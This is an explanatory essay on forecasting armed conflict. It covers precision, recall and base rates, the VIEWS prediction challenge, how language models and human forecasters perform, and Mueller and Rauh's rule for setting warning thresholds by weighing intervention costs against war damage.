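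Robert Blair, Christopher Blattman and Alexandra Hartman avoided the shortage of events by forecasting riots, murders, lynchings and other local violence, which is much more common than the onset of armed conflict. They surveyed 242 communities in Liberia and trained their models to predict violence in 2010 from risk factors measured in 2008. They then forecast violence for 2012 before collecting the 2012 data, so the outcomes could not influence the forecasts.

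The ROC AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, depending on the definition of violence. In an early version of the study, the models predicted up to 88% of the violence in 2012, but with so many false alarms that accuracy was between 33% and 50%. If one community in six had violence, 88% recall and 50% accuracy imply a false positive rate of about 58% and a precision of about 23%. A peacekeeping force could use these forecasts, since roughly one visit in four would be to a community that later had violence. With the same recall and false positive rate at the 0.17% base rate of leadership changes, only about one warning in 385 would be right.

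### A forecast from 2011, nine years later

*Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, which Håvard Hegre and others released in 2011, has had the longest check of any published forecast. It forecast whether a country would have internal armed conflict in a given year, including conflicts already under way. On test data for 2007 to 2009, a threshold of 30% gave a recall of 79% and a false positive rate of 8.5%. About 15% of countries had such a conflict at the time, so precision was about 62%.

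After nine years of outcomes, PRIO researchers concluded that it had been possible in 2009 to predict later civil wars. Their model did better on major wars than on low-level conflicts, and it missed some region-wide changes.

The forecasters also expected the share of countries in conflict to keep falling, and so far it has not. UCDP counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. A model can therefore rank countries well for years while getting the overall level of risk wrong. When the base rate is higher than forecast, precision will be too, even though the model is no better at telling countries apart.

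### The VIEWS prediction challenge

In 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast conflict deaths for the same period with the same data. In an earlier VIEWS competition, researchers had forecast changes in the number of deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that pooling the entries gave a significantly better forecast than the average entry. But a forecast of no change beat most individual models on common measures, and the models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

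*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 models from 13 teams. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, either for every country, for about 13,000 grid squares in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. They submitted their final forecasts in late June 2024. A July preprint, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), set out the models and scoring rules before the results came in. Each team also forecast the years 2018 to 2023, since a single year gives little data.

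Teams forecast the number of deaths in conflicts involving a state, as UCDP records them. About 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months have no such deaths. For each unit, a team submitted up to 1,000 possible values drawn from its forecast distribution. If 950 of 1,000 values are zero, the team is giving a 5% chance of at least one death. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measured here in deaths.

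The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks. The table gives the average CRPS of each for 2018 to 2023.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Countries | Grid squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 0.45 |
| Last month | The latest known figure continues | 158.2 | 2.15 |
| Conflictology | Each of the last 12 months' figures is equally likely | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Conflictology with neighbours | The same, adding the surrounding squares | – | 0.45 |
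| Twenty-year history | Random months from the past 20 years | 56.2 | 0.45 |

Forecasting no deaths does about as well as anything else on the grid. The "last month" benchmark does badly mostly because of 2023, when its average error was 679 deaths per country. Over about 190 countries, that is a total error of nearly 130,000 deaths a month, and the grid scores give almost the same total. The error probably comes from the last phase of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which ended with a truce in November 2022. The benchmark used data up to October, so it forecast another year of that violence.

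In February 2025, with the forecast period still running, PRIO reported that the Conflictology benchmark led for both countries and grid squares. The next best entry for countries was a Markov model, which estimates how likely a country is to move between states such as peace and war, and for grid squares it was the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models ranked first among all contributions for grid squares in the evaluation of the live forecasts. That ranking leaves out benchmarks, so it does not show that their models had overtaken Conflictology. The challenge closed in 2025, and its organisers have put monthly and overall scores on a public leaderboard, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026).

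### Gains and losses from forecasting deaths

Forecasting a distribution of deaths lets a user see dangers that an average or a yes-or-no forecast hides. Hegre and colleagues compare a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none with a 60% chance of one death and a 40% chance of none. The averages are low in both cases, at 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, but only the first forecast includes a possible war. No one has to pick a threshold in advance, so a user who cares about 25 deaths and another who cares about 1,000 can use the same forecast.

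Users can also turn the forecast back into a yes-or-no warning by counting the submitted values above their chosen level. With 1,000 values, the smallest nonzero risk the forecast can show is 0.1%. That is coarse for hard onsets, which occur in only 0.2% of months, because a country with average risk would have two values above zero and could have one or three by chance.

The format loses any emphasis on onset. Conflictology forecasts zero deaths with complete certainty for any country that has been quiet for 12 months. Its recall for onsets after a year of peace is therefore 0% at every threshold, yet it was in first place more than halfway through the challenge. Some entries have the same limit. Hegre and colleagues say that one of the models cannot, by construction, predict the outbreak of conflicts.

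A model can win this way because the CRPS counts deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine for August 2024 to July 2025, nearly the same period. A forecast that was 10% off in Ukraine every month would add as much to the country-level score as missing about 230 new conflicts that killed 25 people each. The organisers partly address this with a second score, which sorts deaths into 11 bands, such as 11 to 25 and 26 to 50, and rewards forecasts for the probability they gave to the correct band. But quiet months dominate the average of that score. The challenge is good evidence on which models best forecast the severity of continuing wars. Researchers would have to score onsets separately to learn how well the models warn of new wars, and the submitted forecasts contain enough information to do that.

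### People, markets and language models

Human forecasters can use information that no dataset contains. The Early Warning Project also ran an opinion pool, in which people gave their own probabilities of mass killing. According to The Monkey Cage, Iraq and Myanmar came closest to a new state-led mass killing in 2014, and early that year the pool had rated both among the most likely candidates. Neither was a clear case, so strict scoring would count both as false alarms.

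*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked several AI models to label a country's next month as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. The study averages precision over the four labels, so rare escalations count as much as common quiet months. This average was below 32% in all but one of the reported results, with or without news articles. Average recall was often exactly 25%, which is the score for giving the same label every time. The models are now more than a year old, and AI forecasting has improved quickly, so newer models may score higher.

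*FutureEval Spring Results*, a more recent report from the forecasting website Metaculus, covers a spring 2026 tournament between professional forecasters and AI bots, with questions on all kinds of topics. The professionals still won, but the gap had nearly closed. Among the bots that Metaculus ran with identical instructions, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, and it came 18th among all bots. A team of the two best bots did slightly better than the best one alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. The report doesn't give a separate precision or recall for conflict.

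Precision and recall from forecasting tournaments would not carry over to country-months, because people write a question only when they think the answer is uncertain. A tournament may ask whether fighting will break out on a tense border by June, but not whether it will break out in Denmark. Suppose 30% of the conflict questions resolve as yes. A forecaster with a ROC AUC of 0.90 would have a precision of 86% at 50% recall. Over all country-months, where the base rate is 0.17%, the same AUC and recall would give a precision of about 2%.

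Tournament questions are also harder because the selection leaves out countries that are obviously safe. A ROC AUC of 0.75 on these questions may therefore reflect more skill than 0.90 over all countries. To compare people with models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same countries and dates, chosen before either made a forecast.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem to a greater degree. A market price can serve as a probability, but traders have little interest in a country that nobody expects to go to war, so no market exists for it. If a war starts there, it will be missing from the record, and recall calculated only from the listed questions will look much higher than it is.

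### What one war can show about a forecast

Critics often judge forecasting by its famous failures. Murphy and colleagues describe Ethiopia as a case that the international community failed to anticipate. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed had made peace with Eritrea and won the Nobel Peace Prize before he sent troops into Tigray in November 2020. The case is clearer evidence of failure by diplomats and commentators than by statistical models. Ethiopia already had deadly political violence in other regions, so under many country-level definitions the Tigray war was an escalation rather than an onset. A model could have correctly given Ethiopia a high risk of conflict in 2020 without predicting a war on that scale.

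Mueller and colleagues do not forecast invasions of one country by another, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 should not count as a miss for conflictforecast.org. It does show a limit to what the system covers. On 18 February, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, but he based that on intelligence that no public dataset contains.

Ethiopia and Ukraine still strongly affect the scores of models that forecast deaths. They account for nine of the ten largest country-level errors from 2018 to 2023 for a benchmark that always forecasts zero.

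Other forecasts look like errors but may not be. VIEWS forecasts showed some signs of falling risk in Mozambique for 2020 to 2022, but the insurgency in the north grew, and insurgents captured a port in August 2020. The forecast may have been reasonable, because a falling risk can still be high. The 2011 forecast put the risk of civil war in the United States at around 10% for each year from 2010, and no war occurred. If the years were independent, a country with a true annual risk of 10% would have about a 31% chance of going 11 years without a war.

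Misses are inevitable when many places each have a low risk. Mittermaier and colleagues describe a grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where many people died although more than 99% of their forecast values were zero. They forecast 13,110 squares each month. If 10,000 of these each had a true risk of 0.1%, ten would have deaths in an average month, and each would look like a failure even if the forecast had given the correct risk.

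A single event can help to compare two forecasters who both gave a probability for it. If one gave a war a 10% chance and the other 1%, and the war happens, the evidence favours the first by ten to one. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to one, so it would take about 24 such cases to cancel out the one war. This comparison works only if someone chose the case before the outcome was known. People remember the surprise wars, which are the ones forecasters missed, so a list of famous failures will make any system's recall look close to zero. False alarms, by contrast, are mostly forgotten, and a few of them may be cases where the warning helped to prevent the war.

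## Choosing a threshold by the cost of false alarms and missed onsets

Kennedy (2015), in *Making useful conflict predictions*, points out that the rarity of onsets makes it hard to estimate a model and to choose a threshold. Many forecasters set the threshold by convention, such as where F1 is highest, where the error rates are equal, or where the model flags thirty countries. A user who can estimate what it costs to act on a warning, and what acting achieves, can calculate a threshold instead.

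### The cost rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs I, whether or not a conflict was coming. If one was coming, the action prevents it with probability p, which avoids damage D. For a country with risk s, the expected losses are:

without acting: sD

with acting: I + s(1 − p)D

Acting is cheaper when s × p × D is greater than I, so the threshold is:

threshold = I / (pD)

For example, a mediation effort that costs $10 million, succeeds one time in ten and avoids $5 billion of damage when it does is worth making wherever the risk of conflict is above 2%.

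A threshold set by the costs of false alarms and missed onsets does not depend on the base rate or the model's skill. A better model places more countries clearly above or below this threshold but does not change it, unlike one chosen by F1. This rule requires calibrated forecasts. If countries with a stated risk of 4% have a true risk of 1%, the user will act too often.

Other fields write the rule in terms of the costs of the two errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security alerts, gives the threshold as C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. This matches the rule above if C_FP is I and C_FN is pD − I, the extra loss from a miss compared with a hit. It is easy to use the full damage D for C_FN by mistake, which assumes that acting on a warning always stops the war. If the damage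 is 100 times the cost of acting and action succeeds 25% of the time, this mistake gives a threshold of about 1% instead of 4%.

*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) likewise places the best threshold where the cost of an unnecessary response equals the expected cost of failure. A collapse usually costs far more than closing a road, so warnings start while the risk is still fairly low. These costs vary by region, so a threshold calculated for one region may be wrong for another.

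### Mueller and Rauh's prevention model

Mueller and Rauh applied this reasoning to their own forecasts. They put the damage from each conflict at $100 billion and the cost of an intervention at $1 billion a month. For comparison, they cited a World Bank estimate that Syria lost $226 billion of output between 2011 and 2016. They found no good estimates of how often prevention works, so they tried success rates of 25% and 5%. They then totaled the costs of hits, false alarms and misses at each threshold over the 187 months of their test, and looked for the lowest total.

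| | 25% success rate | 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold by the cost rule | 4% | 20% |
| Threshold in their simulation | 4.7% | About 20% |
| Interventions per month | About 25 | About 10 |
| Precision | 16% | About 30% |
| Savings compared with no intervention | $13 trillion | $1 trillion |

The 30% is calculated from the savings and the number of interventions and is not a published figure. The gap between 4% and 4.7% makes little difference, because acting on a country between the two costs $1 billion and avoids about $1.1 billion of expected damage.

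A rough calculation comes close to the $13 trillion. The roughly 4,700 interventions cost $4.7 trillion. About 750 of them come before an onset, and a quarter of those, about 190, succeed. These successes avoid $19 trillion of damage, for a net saving of about $14 trillion.

Without forecasts, the same interventions would lose money. Conflict breaks out after about 3% of peaceful months, so spending $1 billion on a randomly chosen peaceful country avoids only $0.75 billion of expected damage. Spending it on a country flagged by forecasts with 16% precision avoids $4 billion.

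### What the savings depend on

The weakest assumption is that every onset costs $100 billion, even one with a single death. The test contains about 1,000 onsets, so the total assumed damage is about $100 trillion, more than the world produced in 2020. Many of these onsets are relapses in the same few countries. If fighting stops and restarts five times in three years, the model counts $500 billion of damage, and preventing one restart counts as saving $100 billion even if the fighting resumes two months later.

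With 16% precision, a 25% success rate and a cost of $1 billion per intervention, the 25 monthly interventions break even on average if each onset causes $25 billion in damage. If the damage is lower, they lose money, and the user should raise the threshold. The table gives the threshold for different amounts of damage at the same cost per intervention.

| Damage from one onset | Threshold, 25% success rate | Threshold, 5% success rate |
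|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4% | 20% |
| $50 billion | 8% | 40% |
| $25 billion | 16% | 80% |
| $10 billion | 40% | Never worth acting |

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of damage to cost, so an intervention that costs $100 million against damage of $10 billion has the same thresholds as the first row. That helps with small countries, where the original amounts are unrealistic. Under Mueller and Rauh's assumptions, each month of their long false alarm in Lesotho cost $1 billion, in a country whose economy produces roughly $2.5 billion a year. They acknowledge that the damage could depend on population.

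They also report hundreds of interventions in countries without recent conflict and conclude that prevention there would have been economically feasible. That is doubtful if each conflict does $100 billion of damage. To break even, 12 of every 300 interventions would have to be in places where a conflict was about to start. The test had only about 30 hard onsets, and a model with a ROC AUC of 0.79 would catch about five of them with its 300 highest-ranked warnings, assuming its scores for onsets and non-onsets follow bell curves of equal width. The interventions would break even if a new war in a long-peaceful country did about $240 billion of damage. That is possible, since such a war can start a cycle of relapses, but nobody has measured the damage.

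*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a later working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models relapses directly. It sorts countries into 12 stages of risk and estimates the probabilities of moving between them. In the model, an intervention shifts these probabilities towards the safer stages by 2%, 5% or 10%. The damage in each stage includes lost output, deaths, displacement and aid. Countries in the most violent stages can't return directly to very low risk, so preventing one escalation can avoid years of losses.

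With the middle assumptions, each dollar spent returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 where violence is already high. The average return in the 2021 model was about $4. The returns are higher partly because interventions cost much less than in the 2021 model. Early action in a country with Pakistan's population costs $164 million a quarter, or about $55 million a month, instead of $1 billion.

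The returns also depend heavily on counting lost economic output. If it is left out, under the most pessimistic assumptions, interventions pay off in only four of the 12 stages, and the case for acting before any violence occurs is weaker. *If You Only Have a Hammer*, a related paper by Rauh, Seimon and colleagues, finds that prevention has substantial benefits, but that they depend critically on using forecasts systematically.

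### The last warning and the average warning

A precision of 16% is consistent with a threshold near 5%, because precision averages over all flagged countries, while the cost rule applies to the flagged country with the lowest risk.

The next table shows a month with 25 warnings and an average risk of 16%, using Mueller and Rauh's costs and a 25% success rate.

| Countries | Risk of each | Expected onsets | Expected damage avoided | Cost | Net gain |
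|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 2.0 | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 10 | 14% | 1.4 | $35 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| 10 | 6% | 0.6 | $15 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| All 25 | 16% on average | 4.0 | $100 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion |

About 94% of the warnings for the ten countries in the third row are false alarms, but acting on them still gains $5 billion. A minister who dropped those countries from the warning list would raise precision from 16% to 23% but forgo that gain.

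The opposite mistake is to keep adding countries because overall precision still looks good. Suppose the user also acts in ten countries with a risk of 3%. This costs $10 billion and avoids $7.5 billion in expected losses, for a net cost of $2.5 billion, even though precision over all 35 warnings is 12%, three times the 4% needed to break even. To find out whether a threshold is too low, a user has to look at the outcomes of warnings just above it.

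Moderate errors in setting the threshold reduce the net gain only slightly. Dropping the ten countries at 6% reduces it by 7%, and adding the ten at 3% reduces it by 3%. But acting only in the five riskiest countries reduces it by 40%. Users therefore need only a rough estimate of their costs, though an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can lose much of the gain.

### Reading a result when fewer than 2% of cases are positive

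Published results rarely include a cost calculation, but a reader can make a rough one from precision. The number of false alarms per correct warning is (1 − precision) / precision, or about 5.7 at 15% precision. Acting on warnings breaks even on average when the expected benefit of acting on a correct one, p × D, equals the cost of acting divided by precision.

| Result | Precision | False alarms per hit | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
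|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Rauh, all cases | 16% | 5 | 6 |
| The running example | 15% | 6 | 7 |
| Mueller and Rauh, 2016 | 8% | 11 | 12 |
| Early Warning Project, top 30 | 3.3% | 29 | 30 |
| Mueller and Rauh, hard cases | 0.8% | 124 | 125 |

Readers need the base rate to interpret precision and the number of onsets to interpret recall. Anticipation Hub (2022), a platform for humanitarian agencies that act ahead of disasters, recommends that developers forecast changes in conflict, such as onset or a rise in intensity, and report performance on all relevant measures.

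A reader should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as "warn wherever there was violence in the past two years". Mueller and Rauh's figures allow a rough estimate of how well that rule performs. Almost 90% of their 2,112 onsets came within two years of earlier violence. The other 210 or so came after two quiet years, when the monthly risk was about 0.5%, so they are spread over about 42,000 country-months. The remaining 14,000 or so country-months fall within two years of violence and contain about 1,900 onsets. Warning in all of them would give a precision of about 14% and a recall of almost 90%.

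At its 4.7% threshold, the model had a precision of 16% and a recall of around 70%. Over all cases, it does not clearly beat a rule that needs only the date of the last death. This comparison is loose, because the model's figures cover only the test years and rounding could put the rule's precision anywhere from 11% to 21%. The rule misses every hard onset, so a model's value depends on how well it predicts those cases. In *Predicting Conflict*, a World Bank paper, Celiku and Kraay (2017) also found that a simple threshold classifier predicted best overall among the methods they compared.

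An even simpler policy is to wait for a war to start and then respond. In their 2016 article, Mueller and Rauh estimate that waiting reduces the number of interventions per prevented war from five to three. They don't think this justifies the delay, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one. Under the cost rule, waiting is better only if an intervention after the outbreak brings at least 60% as much benefit per dollar as an earlier one.

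### Users who can follow only a fixed number of countries

A ministry with staff to study ten countries can't act on 25 warnings. It should rank countries by expected net gain, s × p × D − I, where s is the intervention's success rate, p the risk of conflict, D the damage and I the cost of intervening, and study the top ten. This gives the same ranking as risk alone only if damage, success rate and cost are equal everywhere. Suppose an intervention costs $1 billion and works a quarter of the time. Intervening in a country with a 30% risk of a $10 billion conflict has an expected net loss of $0.25 billion, while intervening in one with an 8% risk of a $100 billion conflict has an expected net gain of $1 billion.

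When two models each issue k warnings for the same set of onsets, precision is hits divided by k, and recall is hits divided by onsets. The model with more hits therefore has both higher precision and higher recall.

They still face the trade-off when they decide how long to make the list. The Early Warning Project's list is a good example because its precision is so low. The next table uses the earlier estimates of how many new mass killings a list would catch at different lengths.

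| Position on the list | Share of these warnings that are correct | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 6.2% | 16 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.4% | 42 |
| 21 to 30 | 1.5% | 67 |
| 31 to 50 | 1.0% | 100 |

Suppose acting on a correct warning is worth 50 times the cost of following a country for a year. A user in this position should stop at about 20 countries. The list's average precision would suggest following many more, because even a list of 50 has a precision of 2.4%, which breaks even at a multiple of about 42.

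If the tenth country on the ministry's list is well above the cost threshold, the ministry has too few staff. In the 25-country example, the eleventh country has a 14% risk, so following it would gain $2.5 billion. Budget officials can compare this gain with the cost of hiring another team.

### F2 when nobody will name the costs

When officials refuse to put a price on a war, some forecasters choose the threshold with the highest F2, which gives recall more weight than precision. By the same argument as for F1, adding a warning raises F2 only if the country's risk is more than a fifth of the current F2, so the threshold is never above 20%. These are the results for the bell-curve model with a ROC AUC of 0.90.

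| Base rate | Threshold with the highest F2 | Recall | Precision | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 54% | 20% | 11 |
| 0.2% | 3% | 25% | 7% | 29 |

A threshold that maximizes F2 catches more events than one that maximizes F1, which has a recall of 35% at the 2% base rate. But F2, like F1, implies a cost ratio that nobody chose and that changes with the base rate. Asking officials whether they would investigate 10 or 30 quiet countries to catch one coming war gives a more stable ratio.

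Another option is to build the costs into the model. HCSS suggests cost-sensitive training, which penalises some errors more than others during fitting, to improve onset models that it considers unfit for early warning. Like rebalancing the data, this may mostly shift the effective threshold, which a user can do without retraining.

### The case against warnings that are usually wrong

The cost rule counts only the money spent on a false alarm. Critics of low-precision warnings argue that the other costs are larger.

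False alarms use up attention. Mueller and Rauh (2016) write that governments and international agencies have little appetite for false alarms because attention is especially scarce there. *CERES* (2026), a paper on a food-crisis warning system, warns that a top-level alert that doesn't come true could draw resources away from genuine crises. When staff are fully occupied, the harm from a false alarm includes the loss of whatever they would have achieved elsewhere.

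CERES publishes probabilities instead of yes-or-no alerts, partly for this reason, but users still have to choose a threshold. The developers advise them to monitor regions just below the top level as closely as those at the top, which in practice lowers the threshold. Small changes to the model can also change the level of regions near a boundary. When the developers varied the model's coefficients by 20%, 4 of 43 regions changed level.

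False alarms may also reduce trust in warnings. In the 25-country example, acting in the ten countries at 6% adds $5 billion to a net gain of $70 billion. If those ten extra warnings made officials less responsive to all warnings, so that the success rate fell from 25% to below 23.75%, the extra $5 billion would disappear. Acting on warnings near the threshold gains very little by definition, so even a small loss of trust can outweigh the gain.

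If each false alarm has an extra cost c, the threshold becomes (I + c) / (pD + c). With Mueller and Rauh's figures and an extra cost of $1 billion, it rises from 4% to 7.7%. The extra cost therefore supports a higher threshold, but c would have to be $23 billion per false alarm to raise it to 50%. Only at that level would a user be justified in ignoring every warning that is more likely wrong than right.

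False alarms can also harm the country they name. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that the expectation of violence distorts an economy and lowers asset prices, so a published warning might drive investors away from a country that would have stayed at peace. Mueller and Rauh add that published forecasts could change what local and foreign actors believe and become self-fulfilling. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* raises the concern that governments and rebels may learn the risk level at which outsiders step in. These are reasons to share some warnings privately, though private forecasts are harder for outsiders to check.

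The costs and benefits also fall on different people. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of environmental tipping points, notes that decisions therefore depend on the motives of whoever makes them. Suppose a donor government pays the whole $1 billion but cares about only a tenth of the damage, because the war would happen elsewhere. Its threshold then rises from 4% to 40%. This mismatch, along with low precision, may help explain why governments wait until violence starts.

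### False alarms that were not mistakes

Defenders of early warning reply that many false alarms mark places that really were at risk, such as northeastern Nigeria, where violence later resumed. In *The Currents of Conflict*, von der Maase adds that missed conflicts are a more pressing problem than false alarms. But if the forecasts are calibrated, the cost rule already accounts for both points. When the threshold is 4%, a 6% risk is a good reason to act despite the 94% chance that no conflict follows, but it isn't a reason to lower the threshold.

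The other reply is that successful prevention makes a correct warning look false. Suppose governments act on all 100 warnings in the running example and succeed one time in five. Of the 15 onsets that would have followed a warning, they prevent three. The record now shows 12 hits in 100 warnings and 27 onsets in total, so precision falls from 15% to 12% and recall from 50% to 44%. In general, if users act on every warning:

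measured precision = precision × (1 − p)

measured recall = recall × (1 − p) / (1 − p × recall)

If prevention always worked, both would be zero, and a perfect warning system would look useless.

This effect can explain only some of the false alarms. If a system has 15 hits and 85 false alarms and prevention works a quarter of the time, 20 onsets were coming and prevention stopped five, which leaves 80 false alarms unexplained. Prevention would have to work 85% of the time to explain all 85, far above the rates that Mueller and Rauh assume. Anyone who makes this argument for a particular system should say what success rate it requires.

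Measuring how often prevention works by counting onsets would take decades. Suppose a group of governments acted each month in a random half of the countries with a monthly risk of about 5%, and prevention worked a quarter of the time. Onsets would follow in 5% of the country-months without action and 3.75% of those with it. The governments would need about 4,200 country-months in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With ten such countries a month, five in each group, the experiment would take 70 years.

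Researchers can learn more quickly by studying violence of any kind, because it is more common than onset. Mueller and colleagues compared countries with similar risks and found that IMF programmes reduced the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points on average. They also cite estimates suggesting that other interventions can achieve reductions of close to 50%. These results suggest that outside action can work, but they come from comparisons rather than experiments and include countries where fighting had already begun. The threshold depends directly on the success rate for preventing a new war in a peaceful country, and that rate is still an assumption.
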